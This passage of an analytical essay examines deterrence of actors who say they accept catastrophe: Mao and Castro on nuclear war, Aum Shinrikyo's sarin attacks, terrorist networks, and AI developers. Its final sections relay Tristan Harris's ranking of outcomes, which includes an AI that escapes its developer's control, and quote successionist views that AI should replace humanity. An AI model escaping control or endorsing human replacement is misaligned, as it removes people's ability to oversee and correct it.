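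Mao also had reasons to exaggerate. He complained that some people in the Communist parties and countries still believed in American strength because America had more steel and aircraft. He pointed out that Britain and France had stopped their attack on Egypt a year earlier after a few words from Moscow, and asked whether steel or a word was stronger. China, he said, had only grenades. A government that cannot respond in kind to a nuclear threat can still try to make the threat useless by convincing everyone that it is not afraid.

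Mao's decisions suggest that he took nuclear weapons seriously. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, date his order for a full-scale bomb programme to January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. He became more confident in that decision when the United States stationed nuclear weapons on Taiwan in 1958. He would have had less reason to want such weapons if he had really thought they could do China no serious harm.

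### How Moscow and Washington read him

The speech shocked the Soviet leaders, who had promised to help China build a bomb. The historians Shen and Xia find that the second Taiwan Strait crisis, in 1958, alarmed them further. In June 1959 Khrushchev withdrew his promise to give China a model bomb for teaching, and by August 1960 he had recalled every Soviet specialist on the project. This attempt to deny China the means to build a bomb came too late, because the Chinese had already learned enough to continue alone.

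By 1963 Khrushchev sounded calmer. When the American envoy Averell Harriman warned him in July about a nuclear China, he replied that the bomb would make Beijing "more restrained", and that those who lacked nuclear weapons always shouted the loudest. His reply matches Waltz's claim that having nuclear weapons makes states more cautious, and it also offers an explanation for how Mao had talked. But Khrushchev had other reasons to play down the danger. He was still trying to avoid a final break with China, and Burr and Richelson think he could not have risked being caught discussing action against another Communist state.

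American officials were more frightened. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. Another official remembered Kennedy musing about an "anonymous airplane" that might take out China's nuclear facilities. The columnist Stewart Alsop, who had access to Kennedy's circle, wrote of "the madness of Mao Tse-tung". Their fears had some basis in China's actions as well as Mao's words. China had fought American troops in Korea, attacked India, and let millions of its own people die in domestic upheavals. The historian Francis Gavin (2020) argues in *How Dangerous?* that if any state was ever resistant to deterrence, it was Mao's China, more so than Saddam Hussein's Iraq or the Islamic Republic of Iran.

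### The strike that Washington studied and dropped

In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, listed ways of forcing China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options included sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks on Chinese nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who sent the list to the defence secretary, called open military force unrealistic because China might sign a ban under pressure and then ignore it. He thought Soviet approval might determine whether an air strike led to a quick surrender or a wider war.

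Kennedy therefore told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme, or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1963 a son of Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington with a plan to drop commandos on the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a place as remote as Baotou without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack instead.

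The Kennedy administration had no full analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change until 1963, when Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, wrote a long study. Johnson reasoned that any Chinese first use would invite ruin, since American weapons could reach China but the United States was out of range of China's. He thought China's military policy was already prudent and that its leaders wanted the bomb mainly to deter an attack on their own territory. In his view, China would certainly gain prestige and might push a little harder at its borders, but the United States could deal with that by reassuring its allies.

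In April 1964 Robert Johnson considered four ways to carry out the strike: American bombing, a Taiwanese air raid, sabotage by agents inside China and a drop of Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States had no suitable agents and Taiwan lacked the bombers. A team of 100 saboteurs could do great damage at one site, but near-simultaneous raids on several would be hard to manage. Even a successful attack would set China back perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt underground behind better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. In terms of the preventive-war sum from the Iranian case, Robert Johnson was arguing that both p, the chance of a Chinese nuclear attack, and r, the share of the risk a strike would remove, were low.

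The official George Rathjens objected that the study understated the threat. He argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than the same loss would hurt China, so a small Chinese force might deter Americans more than the comparison of arsenals implied. This is a fair point about what China might eventually extort, but it is not evidence that China would attack.

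On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers agreed to let China test a nuclear bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack to prevent it, though they would sound out Moscow once more. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, blamed his country's quarrel with China on Mao's "personal megalomania", but he took a Chinese bomb for granted and would not discuss stopping it. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

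The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits Robert Johnson's study in its title with preventing a war. Burr and Richelson are more careful, because they cannot show that the president absorbed the short summaries he was sent. He also had other reasons to avoid war with China. He was running for re-election as the peace candidate, he wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War, and the Soviets had refused to help.

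The intelligence was also poor. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they thought a plant at Baotou was the reactor making it. They believed that the uranium plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule. But the bomb used uranium, and Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the plant that mattered most. Burr and Richelson write that an attack would "undoubtedly" have done far more harm than good. That is a strong claim about an attack that never happened, but the errors about the targets make it more plausible.

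### China with the bomb

On the day of the test, China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Such a pledge is easy to make, but the arsenal China then built was consistent with it. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, Fravel and Medeiros (2010) describe a small, unsophisticated force that China expanded only slowly for more than three decades, even though an enemy might have destroyed it in a surprise attack. A government planning to fight and win a nuclear war would be very unlikely to leave its weapons so vulnerable.

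China's conduct in 1969 was more mixed. In March, according to most historians, Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. China had been a nuclear power for over four years, but the Soviet Union had vastly more warheads. In August Moscow threatened to act against China's nuclear capability, though it may not have meant to follow through. Prime Minister Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart in September, and border talks opened the next month. *The New Balance in Asia* describes how Peking, alarmed by the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, had begun to look to the United States for political support. Mao had dismissed the prospect of half of humanity dying, and his government was reckless to start the fight, but it negotiated and sought support once the danger grew.

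Mao's talk may have differed from this record because he was bluffing, to deny the Americans the leverage that their weapons would otherwise give them. In that case, China should have been fairly careful even before it got the bomb in 1964. Another possible explanation is that having the bomb changed China's incentives, in which case its behaviour should have changed around that year.

Robert Johnson judged that China was already prudent a year before its first nuclear test, which supports the view that its leaders were bluffing. By contrast, Mueller (2010), in *Article Review 1*, quotes Gavin's remark that China became, if anything, "less aggressive and more mature" once it had the bomb. China had fought a ground war against the United States before 1964 and never fought another, although its anti-aircraft crews in North Vietnam later shot down American planes. But American behaviour also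 changed, since President Johnson limited the bombing of North Vietnam partly to avoid a war with China. China's ambush of Soviet troops in 1969 is also evidence against the idea that possessing the bomb is enough to make a country cautious. Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons had much to deter, because no Cold War power was contemplating direct aggression on Hitler's scale.

Bluffing explains Mao's words better than it explains the three decades of restraint, which several causes could each explain. Khrushchev's remark to Harriman is consistent with both the bluffing and the restraint, since a leader may talk belligerently while he is weak and become careful once he has an arsenal to lose.

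The National Institute for Public Policy's *Nuclear Posture and Nuclear Posturing* (2024) rejects the view that Mao was bluffing. It describes him as convinced of a messianic mission and seemingly comfortable with a nuclear catastrophe that might bring on a Communist paradise. It also predicts that China's present leaders will keep enlarging their arsenal rapidly, so the country's earlier restraint may not last. But even if Mao was sincere, he started no nuclear war in the twelve years he had the means to, so his words were a poor guide to his conduct whether or not he meant them.

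### Castro's letter

Castro is the more likely of the two to have meant what he said. By 26 October 1962, the United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and begun a naval blockade. Castro wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, more likely air strikes than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union must not give them the chance to launch a nuclear strike against it first. In the Wilson Center's version, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), that would be the time "for considering the elimination of such a danger". In the JFK Library's blunter translation, Castro wants to "eliminate this danger forever". In both, he admits that the solution is terrible but insists that there is no other.

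Khrushchev settled with Kennedy without consulting Castro. Kennedy had offered to lift the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. In his *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* (1962) of 28 October, Khrushchev reported the agreement and urged Castro not to let hotheads in the Pentagon provoke him, for example into firing on American aircraft. Two days later he answered Castro's request for a nuclear strike. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in '62*, he suggested that Castro had been irresponsible, since the resulting war would have killed millions in East and West and destroyed Cuba.

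On the same day, Khrushchev complained to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný about the letter and said that Castro had no idea what a thermonuclear war was. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) includes the conversation. If Khrushchev was right, Castro was one of the disbelievers, who go ahead because they do not foresee the catastrophe, and a good briefing might have changed his mind.

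Castro denied both charges. A Soviet report from Havana in the Wilson Center Digital Archive records his protest that he had never proposed striking first during the crisis itself, only after an invasion in which Soviet soldiers were dying alongside Cubans. The Soviet representative replied that Moscow had understood that condition and still thought other means should be sought before using nuclear arms. The two sides disagreed about how fairly Khrushchev had described the letter, but neither disputed that Castro wanted to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons. In another letter, on 31 October, Castro added that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them, but that this had not led them to ask for the missiles' removal.

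Castro said much the same to Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defence secretary, at a conference in Havana in 1992. In the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003), McNamara recalled asking Castro whether he had known about the warheads, whether he would have recommended using them, and what would then have happened to Cuba. Castro answered that he had known, that he had in fact recommended using them, and that Cuba would have been totally destroyed.

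Castro's letters are better evidence than the conversation, in which he may have enjoyed, as an old revolutionary, sounding fearless in front of a former enemy. He sent the first letter privately, to the one man who could do what he asked, when he thought the invasion might be days away. He may have been trying to strengthen a wavering ally's resolve, but he ran a real risk that the ally would agree. Mao took no comparable risk when he spoke to a hall of delegates about a war he did not expect soon.

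Even so, Castro accepted nuclear war only if the Americans came to occupy Cuba, when he thought everything he cared about would already be lost. Schelling's point about certain death applies to him, as it did to Iran's leaders in the spring of 2026. Kennedy's promise not to invade removed the condition for Castro's request, although Castro did not trust the promise. In 2010 Castro told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that, knowing what he now knew, the request had not been worth it.

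### Who held the weapons

Castro never had the authority or the capacity to fire the Soviet missiles, as a Macmillan textbook notes in introducing his letter. No invasion came, but Soviet control still mattered because it let Khrushchev trade the missiles away over Castro's objections. If they had belonged to Castro, there might have been no agreement on 28 October, at a time when some of Kennedy's advisers were pressing for an attack.

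The Soviet Union had also brought about 100 battlefield nuclear weapons to Cuba without the Americans' knowledge, according to the History News Network. The agreement with Kennedy did not cover them, and Moscow at first meant to leave them on the island. Khrushchev had sent his deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, to calm Castro down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* reports that Mikoyan grew alarmed at Castro's hostility to the United States and decided, on his own initiative, that the Cubans must not have the weapons.

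On 22 November, Anastas Mikoyan told Castro that Soviet law forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons, although no such law existed. According to notes of the meeting reported by the Miami Herald, Castro asked whether the weapons could stay in Cuba under Soviet control, and then asked when Moscow was going to repeal the law. The weapons left Cuba on 1 December.

Soviet custody was not a complete safeguard either. According to the National Security Archive, scholars have puzzled for years over the command arrangements for the battlefield nuclear weapons. If American troops had landed, a Soviet officer under fire might have had to decide whether to use these weapons, whatever Khrushchev wanted. Sagan's warning that leaders do not hold the weapons themselves applies to cautious leaders as well as reckless ones.

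### What can be learned from wars that did not happen

The country attacked with nuclear weapons in 1945 had none of its own, and no leader who accepted the prospect of nuclear retaliation has gone on to launch a nuclear attack. Historians can therefore study only leaders who did not start a nuclear war. Gavin, who thinks Americans have exaggerated most nuclear dangers, concedes that this lack of evidence weakens his own side of the debate too. It is hard to explain why something did not happen, and two nuclear-armed rivals may stay at peace for reasons unrelated to their weapons.

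A peaceful outcome may be only weak evidence that a leader was bluffing. Suppose an observer in 1964 thought it equally likely that Mao meant what he had said and that he was bluffing, and that a bluffer would never start a nuclear war. If a sincere Mao had a 90 per cent chance of starting one before he died, twelve years of peace should cut the observer's estimate that he was sincere from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If the chance was 10 per cent, the estimate should fall only to 47 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is more realistic, because Mao had spoken of a war that others forced on him, and nobody did. China's record shows that the people who were sure Mao would use the bomb were wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of what he would have done under attack.

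Leaders' requests, orders and preparations are better evidence of their willingness to accept nuclear war than the fact that the world survived. The first test of anyone's claim to accept a catastrophe is therefore whether it predicts their conduct. Claims meant to impress an opponent predict little, and respectable governments make them too. Mueller recounts that Khrushchev asked Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, why he should believe that Americans would fight a nuclear war over Berlin when their allies had told him they would not. Rusk answered that Khrushchev would have to allow for the possibility that Americans were fools. Castro's letter deserves more weight because in it he asked for something Khrushchev might have granted.

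The other test is whether the person who accepts the catastrophe controls the means of causing it. Castro did not control nuclear weapons in October 1962, while Mao did from 1964 until his death. Control can also change quickly. For a few weeks that autumn, Castro hoped to keep nuclear weapons on the island, but Mikoyan distrusted him and invented a law that forbade it.

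## Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda: groups that threats of retaliation could not easily reach

Mao and Castro governed countries that an enemy could threaten to destroy, but a cult or a terrorist network has no cities to lose, and its members may be hard to find or willing to die. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the clearest known case of an organisation that came to want mass death, and it had money and scientists to attempt it. Six years after Aum attacked the Tokyo subway, al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Strategists then argued over whether threats could restrain such groups at all.

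### A cult with scientists and a billion dollars

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, a partly blind acupuncturist, later took the name Shoko Asahara. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, traces how Asahara's prophecy changed. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it by launching attacks. Bleek thinks the turning point was the 1990 parliamentary election, when Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

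By then Asahara's inner circle had already murdered a member who wanted to leave and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son, all in 1989. About a dozen senior followers personally carried out such crimes. Bleek suggests that each crime made the next one easier, and that shared guilt made it hard for anyone to leave. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for.

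Japanese officials estimated Aum's assets at about $1 billion, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Members gave Aum their savings and homes. It also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, sold small bottles of Asahara's bathwater for $20, and apparently collected $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving it alone. Aum had perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 members, mostly in Russia. The Japanese recruits included physicists, a heart specialist and a chemist who reportedly joined because Aum's laboratories were better than his university's.

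Asahara expected to survive the apocalypse and rule afterwards. WWRN's *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara* reports that the Tokyo District Court, which sentenced him to death in 2004, found that he planned to destroy the capital with nerve gas and create a nation under Aum's rule. He therefore had a lot to lose, including his organisation and his hopes of power, and a government could in principle have threatened both.

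### Repeated failure, then the subway

Aum failed far more often than it succeeded. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed its weapons programmes with the help of insiders, some of whom were on death row. The biological programme appears to have harmed nobody. Members studied the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla, hoping to build an earthquake machine, and bought land in Australia to look for uranium. According to the court, a plan to mass-produce rifles produced only some parts and one prototype.

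Aum kept working despite repeated accidents, according to the researchers' summary, which Wittes (2011) reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara decided that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, and Aum came to rely on sarin, a nerve gas. In June 1994, members trying to kill a judge who was hearing a civil case involving Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people.

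On the morning of 20 March 1995, five senior members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five trains in central Tokyo. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* reports 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. The 2004 judgment covered 12 deaths, and some recent Japanese accounts give 14.

### Why the police came late

The police had good reason to suspect Aum eight months before the Tokyo attack. Within a month of the Matsumoto gassing, the local force had traced purchases of suspicious chemicals to an Aum front company, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. But detectives had also made a Matsumoto resident a key suspect, which slowed the search for anyone else.

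In 2025 Takashi Kakimi, the most senior official overseeing the investigation of Aum, published a book about the police's delay in raiding the group. According to a Nippon.com review of it, *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, the national police laboratory found traces of sarin in soil from near an Aum facility on 16 November 1994, but the police did not raid Aum until 22 March 1995. Officials feared for the officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency. They also wanted to use Tokyo's elite detectives, who had no jurisdiction until Aum committed a crime in Tokyo. In February 1995 Aum members abducted a notary's clerk in Tokyo, who died in captivity, and the police named that crime on the search warrant. A newspaper column that Wittes quotes adds that no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

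By March, Aum knew the police were coming. The Yomiuri newspaper had put the soil findings on its front page on 1 January. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations saw documents indicating that soldiers who belonged to Aum had passed on the raid plan, and Kakimi says six followers were in the Tokyo police. Japan's Ministry of Justice says in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* that Asahara ordered the subway attack to prevent the raid, and the court reached the same conclusion.

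### Fear of the police, and lack of skill

Five years earlier, fear of a raid had the opposite effect. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in a land purchase, unaware that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. A senior member told the researchers that Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. According to Bleek, Aum revived the biological programme in 1992. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that police action made Aum shelve its programmes several times, and quotes Danzig calling paranoia "an important disruptive factor".

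Danzig and colleagues write that police pressure can inhibit such work even if it does not deter it. That distinction seems too sharp. Leaders who dismantle a plant because they expect a raid are trying to avoid its consequences, which is deterrence, though it may last only as long as they fear a raid.

In 1990, Aum could save itself by giving up the plant. By March 1995, the police had evidence of a nerve-gas programme and several killings, so Asahara could no longer save the group by stopping. Deterrence works only if the target has a tolerable alternative, and police investigating mass murder can hardly offer one.

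Lack of skill probably limited the harm more than fear did. To keep the work secret, the leaders did most of it themselves, which cut them off from people who knew more. Asahara gave money and authority to favourites with poor judgement, and they exaggerated their progress to please him. Bleek thinks members also lacked the practical experience that the biological work required, and would probably have failed at a later stage even if they had got past the one that stopped them. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, likewise takes the failure of such a rich and determined group as a sign that biological weapons work is harder than many people had claimed.

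Getting scarce materials was less of an obstacle. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was troubled by how easily Aum had shopped for weapons technology around the world. Sales fell through when some American companies became suspicious, but others asked the wrong questions or did not care who was buying. No American intelligence or police agency had seen Aum as a danger before the subway attack.

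### Threatening the people around the attacker

After September 2001, the usual view was that governments had to find terrorists and stop them. Bowen (2002), in *Deterring Mass-Casualty Terrorism*, called disruption and destruction the most realistic options but asked whether deterrence might still help. President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy went further, stating that traditional deterrence "will not work against a terrorist enemy". Trager and Zagorcheva attribute this pessimism to the beliefs that terrorists are irrational, do not fear death, and have no fixed location against which a state could retaliate.

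One reply is that most people in a terrorist network do not plan to die for it. A large attack needs financiers, recruiters, people who arrange travel and housing, and somewhere to prepare. A financier may have property and a social position to lose, and a government that makes the effort can often find him. A government that hosts the group can lose control of its country.

Threats of retaliation against states that host terrorists have a mixed record. The Taliban sheltered bin Laden in Afghanistan and lost power when the United States invaded in 2001, but they may not have expected an invasion. The United States had responded with military force to only three of some 2,400 terrorist incidents against it between 1983 and 1998, and Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that bin Laden took American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia as signs of weakness.

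A weaker threat can also deter a supporter early in a plot, when success is less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that he values success at 100. Just before an attack with an 80 per cent chance of working, only an expected punishment above 80 would stop him. When the plot begins and has perhaps a 10 per cent chance of working, an expected punishment above 10 is enough, so a one-in-four chance of losing something worth 50 would deter him. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore want governments to punish early steps such as fundraising, even though these are often the hardest to detect. They add that a person who would die for a plan certain to succeed may not want to start one that will probably fail.

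Guards, border checks and stronger cockpit doors affect the same calculation by making attacks less likely to succeed. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because American buildings elsewhere were better protected. Critics see this as proof that defences only move an attack to another place. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that terrorists would be keener to attack if they could easily reach their preferred targets. Aum's history only partly supports their argument, since years of failure led Asahara to change his weapons but not his aims.

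### The Philippine test

Trager and Zagorcheva's main evidence comes from the southern Philippines, where the Moro Islamic Liberation Front was fighting for Muslim self-rule. In the 1990s the Front had reportedly let foreign militants train in its camps at bin Laden's request. Its members cared most about their own region, and the United States had little stake in who governed it. The United States could therefore threaten to join the conflict and offer to stay out of it. The threat put the Front's cause at risk as well as its members' lives.

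After 2001, American officials warned the Front that they might list it as a terrorist organisation and withhold $30 million in aid for its area. In November 2002 the Front promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah, an allied Southeast Asian group. It later gave the Philippine army intelligence for operations against other armed groups.

Force achieved less against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group nearby that funded itself largely through kidnapping. In 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in a campaign against it. They killed several hundred members, but most of the leaders survived, and the violence moved to another island.

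The comparison probably makes deterrence look better than it was. A government can negotiate more easily with a group that wants self-government than with one that wants ransom money. And in October 2003, almost a year after the Front made its promise, the American ambassador was still telling it to cut its ties with Jemaah Islamiah. Later research has not settled the matter, and NSI (2024) describes the literature on deterring terrorism as relatively limited.

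### Objections: wrong targets, backlash and a single success

A government can punish an attack only if it knows who was responsible, and after the Matsumoto attack the police suspected the wrong man. Trager and Zagorcheva answer that a state need not find every member, because it can also freeze a group's funds or arm its local enemies. That helps only once the state knows which group to blame. Threats can deter a group's helpers only if they know what they are helping with, and many of Aum's did not. By August 2004, Japanese courts had passed final judgment on 173 people in the Aum cases and suspended the prison sentences of 87, according to the Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2004*. The suspended sentences suggest that many played minor parts. Such people had ordinary lives to lose, so a threat might well have deterred those who understood what they were doing.

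Threats can also backfire. Some groups want the state to retaliate because bystanders' deaths help them recruit, and pressure can lead separate groups to ally. When Western governments froze the foreign assets of the Philippine communist rebels, the rebels announced an alliance with the Front. Trager and Zagorcheva think that Egypt's success against Islamic Jihad may have pushed one of its leaders, Ayman al-Zawahiri, towards bin Laden. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that threats harsh enough to work would require a brutality that Americans would not accept. This objection applies more strongly to threatening militants' families or neighbours than to seizing a financier's money.

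The hardest objection to answer is that a single success may be enough. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that parts of al-Qaeda could not be deterred, because they valued nothing above their cause and wanted nothing the United States could grant. Such a group may stay quiet while it prepares something larger, and its enemies may mistake the lull for successful deterrence. Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of working, ten independent attempts would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, and people who learned from their failures would have a better chance.

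A determined group can also switch to methods that nobody is guarding against. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how the subway attack led American officials to expect chemical and biological terrorism, and how specialists have since debated whether this distracted officials from older methods such as hijacking. The 2001 attackers used airliners, so controls on chemicals would not have stopped them.

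### Training a model and misusing one

Denying a group the means to carry out a project works best when the project needs scarce materials and many skilled people, and when outsiders can see it. But those outsiders must also be able to act, and the Japanese police were not ready to raid Aum until four months after they had laboratory evidence.

Training a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, currently meets all these conditions except the power to act. It takes large teams of specialists, data centres that are hard to hide, and very large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can restrict because few companies can make them. Most of the specialists, like a terrorist network's financiers, have careers and savings to lose. But frontier developers mostly work openly and legally, so a government that wanted to stop one would usually need a new law more than better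 investigators. If training becomes much cheaper, controls on chips and data centres will also become less effective.

Misusing a model that already exists is much harder to prevent in this way, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it and one person can do it in private. A model may also remove the obstacle that most held Aum back, which was that Asahara's followers could not consult outside experts without risking exposure. It could give a small group some of that expertise without adding anyone who might talk. It could not so easily provide the practical experience that Bleek thinks Aum lacked.

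When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can watch for dangerous requests and refuse them, much as some American companies backed out of sales to Aum. This protection depends on the developer's willingness to monitor requests. Once a developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can no longer refuse requests made to it.

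## AI developers who say they would accept human extinction or replacement

Refusing dangerous requests and keeping a model's weights private both depend on the developer wanting to prevent a catastrophe. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, doubts that everyone at the top of the AI industry wants this enough. If he is right, a shared fear of catastrophe would not be enough to restrain the race.

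### Harris's argument

Harris made the argument in April 2026 on the podcast *Making Sense* (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). In the nuclear standoff, he says, each leader could assume, without talking to the other, that his rival did not want to destroy all life on Earth. This shared fear gave both sides a minimum of trust on which they could build agreements. Mao's speech in Moscow had made some people doubt that assumption even then, but Harris is right that nuclear strategists usually made it.

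Harris thinks the assumption fails for AI. Developers who believe nobody can stop superintelligence can tell themselves, if they build the machine that kills everyone, that someone else would have done it anyway. Harris calls this an "ethical off-ramp". They may even gain something from the worst outcome. Harris pictures the heads of OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek racing one another although all of them believe AI could wipe out humanity. For the winner, he says, "the end of the world has your logo on it", because the AI left behind carries its maker's stamp, for example by speaking Chinese rather than English.

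He concludes that the public cannot trust these people to change course at the last moment. He believes they have subconsciously accepted the end of the world and their own deaths for the sake of having built a "digital god", and he wants everyone else to refuse to go along.

In an earlier version from November 2025, which The Singju Post (2025) also transcribed, Harris ranked the outcomes as a developer might see them. In the best outcome, the AI shares the developer's aims and obeys, and the developer becomes emperor of the world. An AI that shares those aims but escapes control would be "not that bad". Even if the AI kills everyone, the developer has the consolation of having created humanity's replacement, while a nuclear war would have offered Soviet and American leaders nothing similar.

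A small extension of the earlier worked example shows how much each part of this argument contributes. Leave out the ordinary rewards of success, and let B be the value a developer places on having built the successor if humanity dies. D and c are the harm and chance of the catastrophe, as before, and c′ is its chance if they hold back, since a rival may cause it anyway. Going ahead is then worth −c(D − B) and holding back −c′D, so the developer goes ahead when

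c × B > (c − c′) × D

If the developer thinks the catastrophe is equally likely either way, the right-hand side is zero and even slight vanity is enough to make them go ahead, however much they dread the outcome. Suppose D = 1,000 and c = 20 per cent. If holding back would lower the chance to 19 per cent, B has to exceed 50. If it would lower the chance to 10 per cent, B has to exceed 500, so the developer would have to care half as much about their legacy as about human survival, and few people can be that vain. Harris's argument therefore depends mostly on the developer believing that the catastrophe is inevitable, and other people can change that belief, for example by showing that rivals have stopped.

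### What can be checked

Developers do say that they believe advanced AI is inevitable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares this remark to one by Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. The writer Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, says someone at a large AI company told her that "we cannot stop" superintelligence at this point. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers are racing because they think somebody else will build it if they don't, according to openparliament.ca.

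It is harder to tell whether developers hold the belief because of evidence or because it excuses them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build something they consider dangerous look for ways to ease the discomfort, such as telling themselves that the good guys should get there first or that the risk is small. A comforting belief can still be true, so a better test is whether the developer slows down when a rival verifiably does.

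Harris has only hearsay to support the idea that leaders see extinction as a kind of legacy. A friend who had interviewed senior people at AI companies told him that, when pressed, they fell back on determinism, then on the claim that digital life will inevitably replace biological life, and then on the claim that this would be good anyway. The friend said they felt they would die either way and preferred to light the fire and see what happened. If that is accurate, some of them are hardly weighing the harms at all. Harris has also heard that a co-founder of a leading company, asked about a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and an 80 per cent chance of utopia, said he would "clearly accelerate". The podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, had heard almost the same story from a friend, and the two stories may describe one conversation.

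No statement by a leader could count against the claim about subconscious motives, because a denial fits it as well as a confession. Harris himself said in 2025 that he thought these people all cared about humanity on some level. A government would learn little from this part of the argument about whom it could deter.

Harris also quotes loosely. He cites a remark by xAI founder Elon Musk about preferring to be around to see what happens, but places it in a Joe Rogan interview in one telling and at an event in France in the other. Musk said something close to it in July 2025, at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model. He thought AI would probably turn out well, but he had more or less accepted that it might not, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. He was expressing a preference about watching the event, although he was also helping to bring it about.

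Harris also cites the investor Peter Thiel, who he says stuttered for 17 seconds when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the human race should endure. Torres (2025) quotes more of the exchange in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Thiel hesitated and said that the question contained many others. When Douthat asked more directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel answered "Yes". He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres, a philosopher who has written widely against such views, regards this as a kind of eugenics. But Thiel did not say in this exchange that he would accept extinction, and Harris leaves out his answer.

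### Successionism and its holders

Better evidence comes from people who say openly that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be fine if it did. The best-known story is about Google co-founder Larry Page. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, whose account appears in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Page argued at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk has often told the story too, and says Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. The two accounts support each other, but both men were arguing against Page, and Musk later became Google's competitor.

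Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and reward), said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He was echoing the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in the 1990s that he thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, and that people should bow out when they had nothing more to contribute. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor". According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Faggella believes humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

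The position of "effective accelerationism", an online movement for faster technological progress, is less clear. In its founding notes of 2022, the movement says it has no particular allegiance to biological life. But Guillaume Verdon, its best-known figure, appears as one of the optimists in the documentary that Harris was discussing in April. These optimists worry about the patients who will die if AI comes too slowly. The movement can therefore attract both people who would accept extinction and people who don't expect it.

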